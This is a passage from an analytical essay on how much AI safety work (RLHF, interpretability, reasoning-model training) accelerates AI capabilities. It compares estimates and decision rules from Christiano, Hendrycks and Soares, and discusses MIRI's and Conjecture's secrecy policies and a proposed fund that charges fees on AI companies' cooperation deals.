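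The result is sensitive to the guessed total. Another reader thought the major companies could hardly have used more than about $50 billion in 2023. If total investment were that small, $10 billion would be a fifth of it and, by the same calculation, would save about three weeks in one year. A lower total would also make the $10 billion estimate less plausible.

The commenter's estimate was longer than Christiano's for two reasons. He thought the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, which might make each dollar three to five times as effective. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Microsoft and Google. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, so a good deal of the commenter's final estimate of 8 to 16 weeks comes from the race.

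| What changed | Whose estimate | Time by which AGI or similarly powerful AI arrives sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| 2–5 percent more investment for one year | Christiano | Less than a week |
| 2–5 percent more investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| ChatGPT's release | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| ChatGPT's release | The commenter | 8–16 weeks |

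Christiano called the estimate of his own effect a wild guess. Its two parts are consistent, since he thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent, and 0.3 percent of four years is about four days. He said he hadn't thought much about the estimate for ChatGPT's release, and the commenter's multiplier was also a guess. None of these figures comes from data on how investment affects AI progress, so the agreement to within a factor of about ten shows only that two informed people had fairly similar intuitions.

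The two estimates for ChatGPT's release include the effects of causes other than RLHF. If RLHF accounts for half of the effect, as the commenter suggested, Christiano's range falls to half a week to two weeks and the commenter's to four to eight weeks. Both ranges would shrink further if another company would soon have made a similar product without the safety team's work.

Christiano extended his estimate for additional researchers to the case where a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about advancing capabilities. He expected them to speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent, or under four days per year, since they wouldn't be trying to. But this is an average across a field, and critics picked out RLHF because they consider it exceptional. If 99 safety projects have no effect on capabilities and one brings progress forward by three months, the average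 gain per project is less than a day. Christiano accepted that the facts of a particular case could override his general estimate.

### How far ChatGPT moved the boom forward

Christiano suggested asking how much investment an event moved forward, and by how long. Suppose a boom in AI starts D weeks earlier than it otherwise would, and AI progress is g times as fast during the boom as before it. In those D weeks, developers make progress that would have taken gD weeks at the old pace, so they are (g − 1)D old-pace weeks ahead. Covering the same ground during the boom would take

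time saved = D × (g − 1)/g.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. Christiano thought that by then, at the latest, people would have noticed how capable language models had become. If he is right, D is 15. The other delays in the table are illustrative, as are all the values of g.

| How much earlier the boom began | Progress 1.2 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast | Twice as fast |
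|---|---|---|---|
| 15 weeks | 2.5 weeks saved | 5 | 7.5 |
| 1 year | 8.7 | 17 | 26 |
| 3 years | 26 | 52 | 78 |

With a 15-week delay, Christiano's range of one to four weeks is plausible unless the boom made progress much faster. The commenter's range is plausible only with a longer delay or a very large change in the pace of progress. The delay could well have been longer, because the same alignment techniques helped OpenAI turn GPT-4 into a product. Without RLHF, GPT-4 might have come out as another tool for developers, and the public might have taken longer to notice it.

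The formula assumes that the boom would have been the same whenever it began. Christiano expected an overhang to make a later boom more abrupt, in which case ChatGPT's early release saved less time than the table suggests. An early boom also brought more companies into the race, and the commenter worried that two giant companies with little experience of caution would make regulation harder. Another reader replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that sudden changes in art and writing might make the public want regulation. The calculation in weeks leaves out these effects, which could matter more than the change in timing.

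### Safety-minded people and the scaling of language models

Christiano thought people concerned about safety had accelerated AI much more by deliberately building larger models. In his view, AI researchers kept overvaluing clever ideas and undervaluing the simple step of spending more on the same design. OpenAI corrected this mistake earlier than others would have, mainly by training GPT-3. He didn't count this as a side effect of safety research, because the people involved knew they were making a big advance in capabilities.

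Safety researchers didn't invent the underlying technology. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Alec Radford at OpenAI built the first GPT without any alignment purpose. Dario Amodei then joined Radford in making the models larger. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer at a time when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale more gradually, but Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible and delay releasing the result, to gain a lead over less careful competitors.

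Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group had believed more strongly than most people at OpenAI that models would keep improving with more computing power. The group also believed that scaling alone was not enough. In a conversation among Anthropic's founders, transcribed by Coconote, he connected the two beliefs by calling RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because smaller models weren't smart enough for it.

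If this is true, the estimates above leave out what may be RLHF's largest effect. The plan to align language models with human feedback would have helped bring about the larger models, which contributed far more to general capabilities than the feedback did. But RLHF was hardly the only reason OpenAI paid for the computers. Although it may have been the main reason for Amodei's group, Hao reports that Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to take the biggest possible risk.

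GPT-3 influenced other companies, though more slowly than ChatGPT did. DeepMind put more resources into language models after seeing it. At Google, Jeff Dean proposed pooling research teams' computing power to train one giant model, but the company's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Meta's researchers also asked for more resources and didn't get them. Hao concludes that only OpenAI had the mix of money, ideology and ambition to scale so early. A critic of Anthropic's founders guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed.

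Christiano puts less weight on individual decisions and more on trends such as better chips. Google and Meta are evidence against this view, since both had the money and the researchers but still waited. However, chips became cheaper every year, so within a few years many companies could have afforded an experiment that only OpenAI would pay for in 2020.

Even if the delay without OpenAI had been only one year, the table gives a saving of about two months or more, compared with a few weeks for ChatGPT's early release. This supports Christiano's view that deliberate scaling mattered more than RLHF as a technique. It is a weak defense of the safety community, because several of the people who scaled the models justified scaling as a way to make AI safe. But safety-minded people aren't solely to blame, since Radford, Sutskever, Altman and Microsoft also had essential roles.

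### Reinforcement learning in reasoning models

In his January 2023 defence of RLHF, Christiano said it didn't appear to increase the abilities most relevant to catastrophic risk. He argued that it mainly made models more useful, and so affected danger indirectly through investment. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, directly improving their mathematics, programming and multi-step planning. OpenAI's decision to stop reinforcement learning on its newest models during the 2026 pause shows how important this stage of training has become.

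Reasoning training and RLHF differ in where the reward comes from. RLHF relies on people's preferences, while DeepSeek-R1's rule-based rewards needed no human ratings. Rewarding a system for a correct result is also much older than RLHF, and researchers working on games and robots already knew how to do it.

The two methods share much of the engineering, though. In both, a large language model writes many answers, and training adjusts its weights based on the rewards for those answers while preserving its ability to write sensibly. Irving's team had to build much of its infrastructure for working with language models from scratch in 2018 and 2019. Companies that used RLHF on their chatbots then gained years of practice before they trained reasoning models.

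If this practice brought reasoning models forward by eight weeks, and progress is 1.5 times as fast with them, the formula gives a saving of 2.7 weeks. That is about as much as Christiano's estimate for the entire release of ChatGPT. The eight-week figure is invented, but it doesn't seem too high for a method that companies had used for years. Estimates from early 2023 therefore probably understate what RLHF contributed to capabilities.

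The growth of reinforcement learning also supports part of Christiano's defence. He predicted that RLHF would become more important, and that it would become increasingly clear that others would have developed it anyway. Once models could solve hard problems often enough to earn rewards, companies everywhere had a strong reason to try reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's success shows that a company outside OpenAI's circle could do it well, but not that it would have invented everything itself, because it could read years of published work on RLHF. The early safety research most likely made reasoning models arrive somewhat sooner, but they would probably have arrived eventually without it.

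### Interpretability and new model designs

Hendrycks considered interpretability a much safer choice than RLHF. He said he couldn't name a case in which interpretability research had made a leading model more accurate, and that experimental researchers weren't getting ideas for such improvements from it. Christiano agreed that interpretability doesn't always advance capabilities much, but he thought its effect was often far from zero. He thought research that really explained what models were doing would be especially likely to help people improve them.

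Another participant in the discussion gave H3, a language model design published in December 2022, as a possible example. A transformer uses a mechanism called *attention* to look back at every earlier word. The computing this takes grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs about 100 times as much. A *state space model* instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so its computing grows only in proportion to the length, but such models were worse at language.

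The H3 researchers used small artificial tasks to find out why. One drew on *induction heads*, which interpretability researchers at Anthropic had found in transformers. An induction head looks for an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. After reading "Marie Curie" once, for example, the model can predict "Curie" when "Marie" comes up later. Existing state space models struggled to recall earlier words and compare words across a text, so the researchers designed H3 to do both.

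A small language model that combined H3 with two layers of attention had a *perplexity* 1.0 lower than a comparable transformer on a collection of web pages. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The largest H3 models tested had 2.7 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3.

H3 shows that an interpretability finding can help researchers design a more capable model, but it is weaker evidence that interpretability sped up the field. Researchers had tested whether neural networks could recall earlier items long before anyone described induction heads, and another of the H3 tasks came from that research. They might well have noticed the same weakness without Anthropic's work. Much of H3's practical value also came from a faster way to run its calculations on graphics processors, which had nothing to do with interpretability.

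The idea eventually reached commercial products. Mamba, a 2023 state space design, built on H3, and IBM's Granite 4.0 models of 2025 combine a later version of Mamba with attention. The models' main advantage is that they process long texts with less memory, so they don't contradict Hendrycks's statement about the accuracy of leading models. But his list of general capabilities includes efficiency and scalability. By that standard, accuracy is too narrow a test, because a developer can use the computing power saved by a more efficient design for a larger model.

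Interpretability's small effect so far may also reflect how little of a model's behaviour it could explain. An engineer who learns why a model makes mistakes in long calculations can detect those mistakes or train a model that makes fewer of them. Both uses become more likely as the explanations improve. RLHF had a similar history. In 2020 it had contributed little to any widely used product, so a reviewer who looked only at its record would have concluded that it was harmless. Interpretability's record is a good reason to expect less acceleration from it than from RLHF, but researchers who find a way to improve training with explanations should check its effect on capabilities before they publish it.

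## How much capability progress a safety project may cause

Researchers who learn that a safety method also makes models more capable must decide whether to continue, and funders whether to fund the work. Hendrycks, Christiano and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have each proposed a way to decide. They disagree about how much of alignment research people can speed up, and about how far researchers can trust their judgement of their own projects.

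### Avoiding externalities or weighing them

Hendrycks wants safety researchers to affect general capabilities as little as possible. He agrees that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress is what ultimately matters, so a safety project that also advances capabilities can be worthwhile in principle. But the standard that makes a choice right may differ from the best procedure for choosing. A doctor may think the right treatment is the one that does the most good, and still refuse to treat relatives because people judge badly when they are close to the patient.

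Safety researchers have similar reasons to doubt themselves. They like their own projects, their employers compete to build better models, and the effects of research are hard to predict. Hendrycks also thinks that a field with many researchers needs a measurable goal, though he adds that he might just be particularly risk-averse.

*Project Proposal*, a call for research on this trade-off, gives some support to his worry about motivated reasoning. Its author knew of no thorough attempt to work out when safety researchers should worry about advancing capabilities, and suspected that many of them were unworried because they wanted to keep doing their research. The author proposed that one to four people spend up to two years on the question.

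Christiano would weigh the externality against the benefit:

value of a project = safety progress − X × acceleration.

X is the number of units of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration. Christiano preferred a project that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities to one that yields 1 of safety and none of capabilities, where each unit takes about the same work to discover. By his formula, the first project is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1, so the first is better if X is below 9. The ratio of safety to capabilities favours the second, because 1 divided by 0 is infinite. Taken literally, it ranks any project that yields some safety and no capabilities, however small the benefit, above every project that advances capabilities.

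Christiano said he had seen no reasonable rough calculation that supported so much emphasis on externalities. He thought strictly avoiding them would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety for small delays. Hendrycks answers that researchers have plenty of useful projects without externalities, such as most work on resisting adversarial attacks. He acknowledges that there would be more reason to accept capability gains if safety research became impossible without them.

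### Research that takes a fixed number of years

Soares argues that research can be harmful on balance even if it advances alignment more than capabilities. In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are divided into five-year pieces, which 180 people working in parallel could finish in five years. The other 100 are divided into four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that brings AGI forward by two years leaves only 24, so alignment fails even if the project completes all 900 person-years of the five-year pieces.

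Soares expects the slow part of safety research to be mostly theory. He doubts that anyone could have produced something like Einstein's general relativity without spending years rebuilding the basic concepts, and he thinks a field sometimes has to wait for a new generation to see what is wrong with its ideas. Observing how current models behave is much easier to divide among many people.

He doesn't reject every project with an externality. He is more favourable to theoretical work on agents and optimisation, partly because it advances the slow research. In the toy model, a project that cut a year from each 25-year piece of research would be worthwhile even if it brought AGI forward by six months.

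A commenter doubted that much of this theory could progress separately from capabilities. He compared the theory to nuclear fusion, where people can't work out how to make a reactor safe without learning how to build one. If he is right, theorists who are waiting to test their ideas on better systems lose little when those systems arrive early.

Automated researchers might also shorten the 25-year pieces by thinking faster than people. But Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that, contrary to a common assumption, doubling the number of researchers doesn't always double the speed of progress. Some steps in an experiment also have to follow one another, which the article calls serial depth. Faster thinking therefore helps most with theory, and less with research that has to wait for a long training run.

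Christiano expected even a large safety field to speed up progress by less than 1 percent. Over 26 years, a 1 percent speed-up would bring AGI forward by about three months. Bringing it forward by two years, the loss Soares describes, would take a speed-up of about 8 percent.

### One project judged by all three rules

Suppose AGI is 26 years away and a team is choosing between two projects. A tool that explains why models make mistakes would yield 10 units of safety knowledge, but developers would also use it to train better models, and AGI would arrive two months earlier. A test for deception would yield 4 units and have no effect on the date.

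Under Hendrycks's rule, the test is better. By Christiano's formula, with X in units of safety per month, the tool is worth 10 − 2X and the test is worth 4, so the tool is better if X is below 3. In Soares's model, the choice depends on whether the slow research still fits into the 25 years and 10 months that the tool leaves.

| | Slow research takes up to 25 years 10 months | Slow research takes between 25 years 10 months and 26 years |
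|---|---|---|
| X below 3 | Christiano and Soares favour the tool, Hendrycks the test | Christiano favours the tool, Hendrycks and Soares the test |
| X above 3 | Soares favours the tool, Hendrycks and Christiano the test | All three favour the test |

If the slow research takes more than 26 years, it finishes too late with either project, so the toy model gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

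Christiano's formula can include Soares's objection if X can vary. Losing two months does little harm when there is time to spare, but if the slow research would otherwise finish just in time, the loss makes it finish too late. Soares's argument is therefore best understood as a claim that X is much larger than people assume.

Nobody knows how long the slow research takes. If any length from 0 to 50 years is equally likely, the chance that it would finish during the two lost months is 2/600, or a third of 1 percent. Suppose the parallel research has a 50 percent chance of finishing in time. The tool is then worth building only if it raises that chance by about a third of a percentage point more than the test would. That is a large improvement for one team, since about 150 of them would raise the chance from 50 percent to 100 percent. If the tool brought AGI forward by only four days, close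 to Christiano's guess for his own work on RLHF, it would need to add about 0.02 percentage points more than the test.

Soares would probably reject the 50 percent, because he doesn't think the parallel research is the bottleneck. If that research will be finished in time anyway, no project can improve its chances, and no benefit offsets the days lost to acceleration.

Hendrycks's stricter rule protects against errors in these estimates. If X is 4, the tool is worth 10 − 8 = 2, less than the test. But a team that wrongly expects it to bring AGI forward by only half a month will value it at 8 and build it. If X is 1, however, the tool is worth 8, and a team that follows the rule will choose the test and lose half of that value. The rule is therefore more attractive when acceleration is very harmful or researchers are very biased. It also suits funders, who can measure a method's effect on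 benchmarks but can't look up X.

### MIRI's decision not to publish

How much capability progress a result causes also depends on who learns about it. In November 2018, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit for safety (Soares, 2018, *2018 Update*).

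One reason was that MIRI couldn't predict where its theories would lead. Soares gave interval arithmetic as an example of a harmless discovery. It calculates a lower and an upper bound instead of a single answer, such as 1.41 and 1.42 for the square root of 2. This makes errors visible but doesn't make the calculation faster, so publishing it wouldn't speed up AI. But probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, even though it can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself. If MIRI's work was more like probability theory, publishing it might do harm, and it could take years to find out which it resembled.

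The other main reason for MIRI's new policy was psychological. Researchers had been avoiding ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't yet considered, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. The policy let them explore an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to share.

Soares expected substantial drawbacks. He thought MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get outside criticism, work with others on the same problems, and show donors that it deserved their money. He still expected research to go faster overall. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, welcomed the experiment because others could learn from its consequences. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

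Two years later, MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less progress than expected on the new research, which MIRI was scaling back. MIRI also kept most of its other work private by default, according to its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), although it had written up some of that work for the public. The new research was speculative and might have failed in public too, so the disappointing result doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. But outsiders can't tell whether the ideas were bad or criticism would have improved them, so they have learned much less from the experiment than Clark hoped.

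The nondisclosure policy probably matters less to MIRI now, because in 2024 MIRI expected to prioritize policy and communications over research. The problem with donors has lasted longer. During the 2025 fundraiser, a reader asked for more information about undisclosed projects, such as their costs and the hours spent on them. A MIRI employee replied that the fear of accelerating AI explained the closed research, but not the lack of complete lists of outputs and spending.

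Soares also argued that there is less reason to keep new theories about minds secret if deep learning is already close to AGI, because the theories would have little time to influence capabilities. This reasoning doesn't apply to a method that developers can use on their current models.

### Secrets inside a company and papers on interpretability

The *Internal Infohazard Policy* of Conjecture, an AI alignment company, covers sharing within the organisation. An *infohazard* is information that could do harm if it spread. Conjecture labels every internal project secret, private or public. Staff may discuss secret projects only with selected individuals, private projects only with selected groups, and public projects with anyone, though with discretion. If unsure, they ask the project's leader or a coordinator.

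The policy is based on how the chance of keeping a secret falls as more people know it. If n people know a secret and each keeps it with probability p, independently of the others, it stays secret with probability pⁿ. With 30 people, the chance is 74 percent if each is 99 percent reliable, 21 percent if each is 95 percent reliable, and 4 percent if each is 90 percent reliable. With five people who are each 95 percent reliable, it is 77 percent.

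But only the five people who know the secret can find mistakes in the work. Readers of the policy worried that a coordinator who was slow to answer would hold up projects, and one recommended that at least two people know every secret in the organisation. Another pointed out that the document mostly describes a process and gives little help in deciding which ideas are dangerous.

That decision is especially hard in interpretability. If researchers publish an explanation of how a model works, others can check it and use it to look for deception in their own models. A mistaken explanation that nobody checks could make a dangerous model look safe. But a good explanation may also help people build more capable models, as the example of H3 suggests.

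How much a safety paper advances capabilities depends largely on what it reveals. A way to detect lies in an existing model helps the people overseeing that model more directly than the people designing the next one. An explanation of why a design forgets earlier text is more useful to designers. The effect also depends on how soon others would find the same result. If they would find it in six months, secrecy can delay its use in capability research by at most six months, and may delay safety researchers elsewhere by just as long. Soares recognised this drawback in 2018, and added that people might waste effort discovering the same thing twice.

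Some people therefore advise safety researchers to study whatever teaches them most and keep any important capability insight to themselves. One commenter on Soares's argument thought that new researchers harm their own development by avoiding capability ideas, most of which don't work anyway. He estimated that one doctoral student has about zero effect on when AGI arrives. Another commenter agreed that researchers should withhold important insights but objected to the "about zero" estimate, because most individuals also have almost no chance of solving alignment. A student should compare the two small effects instead of ignoring one.

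A student with one unexpected result can easily withhold it, but withholding is much harder for someone whose job prospects depend on publications. It also works only if people recognise a dangerous insight when they have one. Withholding does little good at a company that builds AI, where a safety researcher may keep a result out of the journals while colleagues use it in the next model. This gives the company an advantage and prevents outside researchers from examining the result.

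### A fee on cooperation and a limit on correlation

In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes a funding rule based on measurement. He starts from a model of an AI race with a "Suicide Region", a range of project values in which companies rush to release first even though the risk of catastrophe makes the expected value negative. He wants to pay for enough safety research to close this range before the leading company reaches it.

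The money would come from a voluntary organisation that arranges deals between AI companies to share computing power, data and designs. Such deals speed up AI, so the organisation would charge a fee equal to the expected harm:

fee = λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ.

Here λ is the rate at which safety research makes progress, τ is the time spent on it before release, and D is the damage from a catastrophe. A deal multiplies the value of each company's project by k, and that value otherwise grows at rate μ. If the companies are equally large, each saves about (k − 1)/μ years, so the last factor is the total time the two save.

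Suppose λ is 0.1 a year and τ is five years, so the chance of a safe release is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent. If k is 1.05 and μ is 0.2 a year, each company saves three months, and the fee is about 3 percent of D. Two companies worth $1 trillion each would gain $100 billion from the deal. They would accept a $30 billion fee if D were $1 trillion, but not a $300 billion fee if D were $10 trillion. Refusing would be the right result in Pigou's terms, but the fund would then receive nothing. Companies also pay nothing for speeding up on their own, so the fee is much narrower than a tax on all capability work.

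Kapelko expects companies to join because finding a partner and agreeing on terms without help costs more than the fee. The organisation would try to prevent later private deals by excluding any company it caught making them.

The fund would pay only for projects with a low correlation with general capabilities, measured by Ren and colleagues' method. Kapelko writes this correlation as ρ and assumes that a share ρ of the money speeds up capabilities while the rest improves safety. More funding can help only if

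ρ < τΓα/(τΓα + L*κ).

Γ is how much further project values have to grow before companies rush to release, and L* is how much safety is still missing. α is how efficiently money improves safety, and κ is how efficiently it advances capabilities. The limit on ρ is therefore stricter when more safety is missing or when leaked money speeds up capabilities more.

In this made-up example, τ is 5 years, Γ is 3, L* is 2 and μ is 0.2 a year before any leakage. Each $1 billion of annual funding adds 0.02 to α and 0.1 to κ, so the limit on ρ is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6.

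| ρ | Funding per year | Enough safety after | Rush to release after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $4 billion | 7.1 years | 9.4 years |
| 0.7 | $4 billion | 16.7 years | 6.3 years |
| 0.7 | $100 billion | 0.67 years | 0.42 years |

With ρ at 0.7, safety comes too late however much the fund spends. Even with ρ at 0.3, spending more isn't always better. The table follows Kapelko's simpler version of the model, which treats the latest rate of safety progress as if it had applied from the start. In his stricter version, safety has to accumulate over time, and the fund succeeds in this example only if it spends between about $2.3 billion and $19 billion a year. Above $19 billion, the leaked money speeds up capabilities too much.

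The condition is a version of Christiano's trade-off, with X equal to L*/(τΓ). Rearranged, it requires that yearly safety progress, minus X times the extra growth in capabilities, exceed a fixed minimum. X falls as the rush to release gets further away. Kapelko's limit on each project is closer to Hendrycks's rule, because it relies on a measurement rather than the researcher's own weighing of costs and benefits.

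Kapelko admits several weaknesses. Governments could ignore a voluntary scheme, and a sudden breakthrough could start the rush before the fund has done its work. There is no accepted estimate of D, and no agreed way to tell which interpretability research mainly helps safety. He replies that the fund would at worst distribute money about the same way as today's donors, who don't filter projects by correlation either. But today's donors don't arrange deals that speed up AI. If the fund chose projects no better than they do, its deals would still speed up AI, and the research it paid for might not make up for that.

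His use of correlation is a more basic problem. Ren and colleagues' correlations compare the scores of different models, so a correlation of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60 percent of the money spent on improving a safety score goes into capabilities. Some of the correlations are also negative, which a share of spending can't be. And because the correlations can change greatly with the sample of models, as they did for R-Judge, the same project could win or lose funding depending on which models the fund tested.
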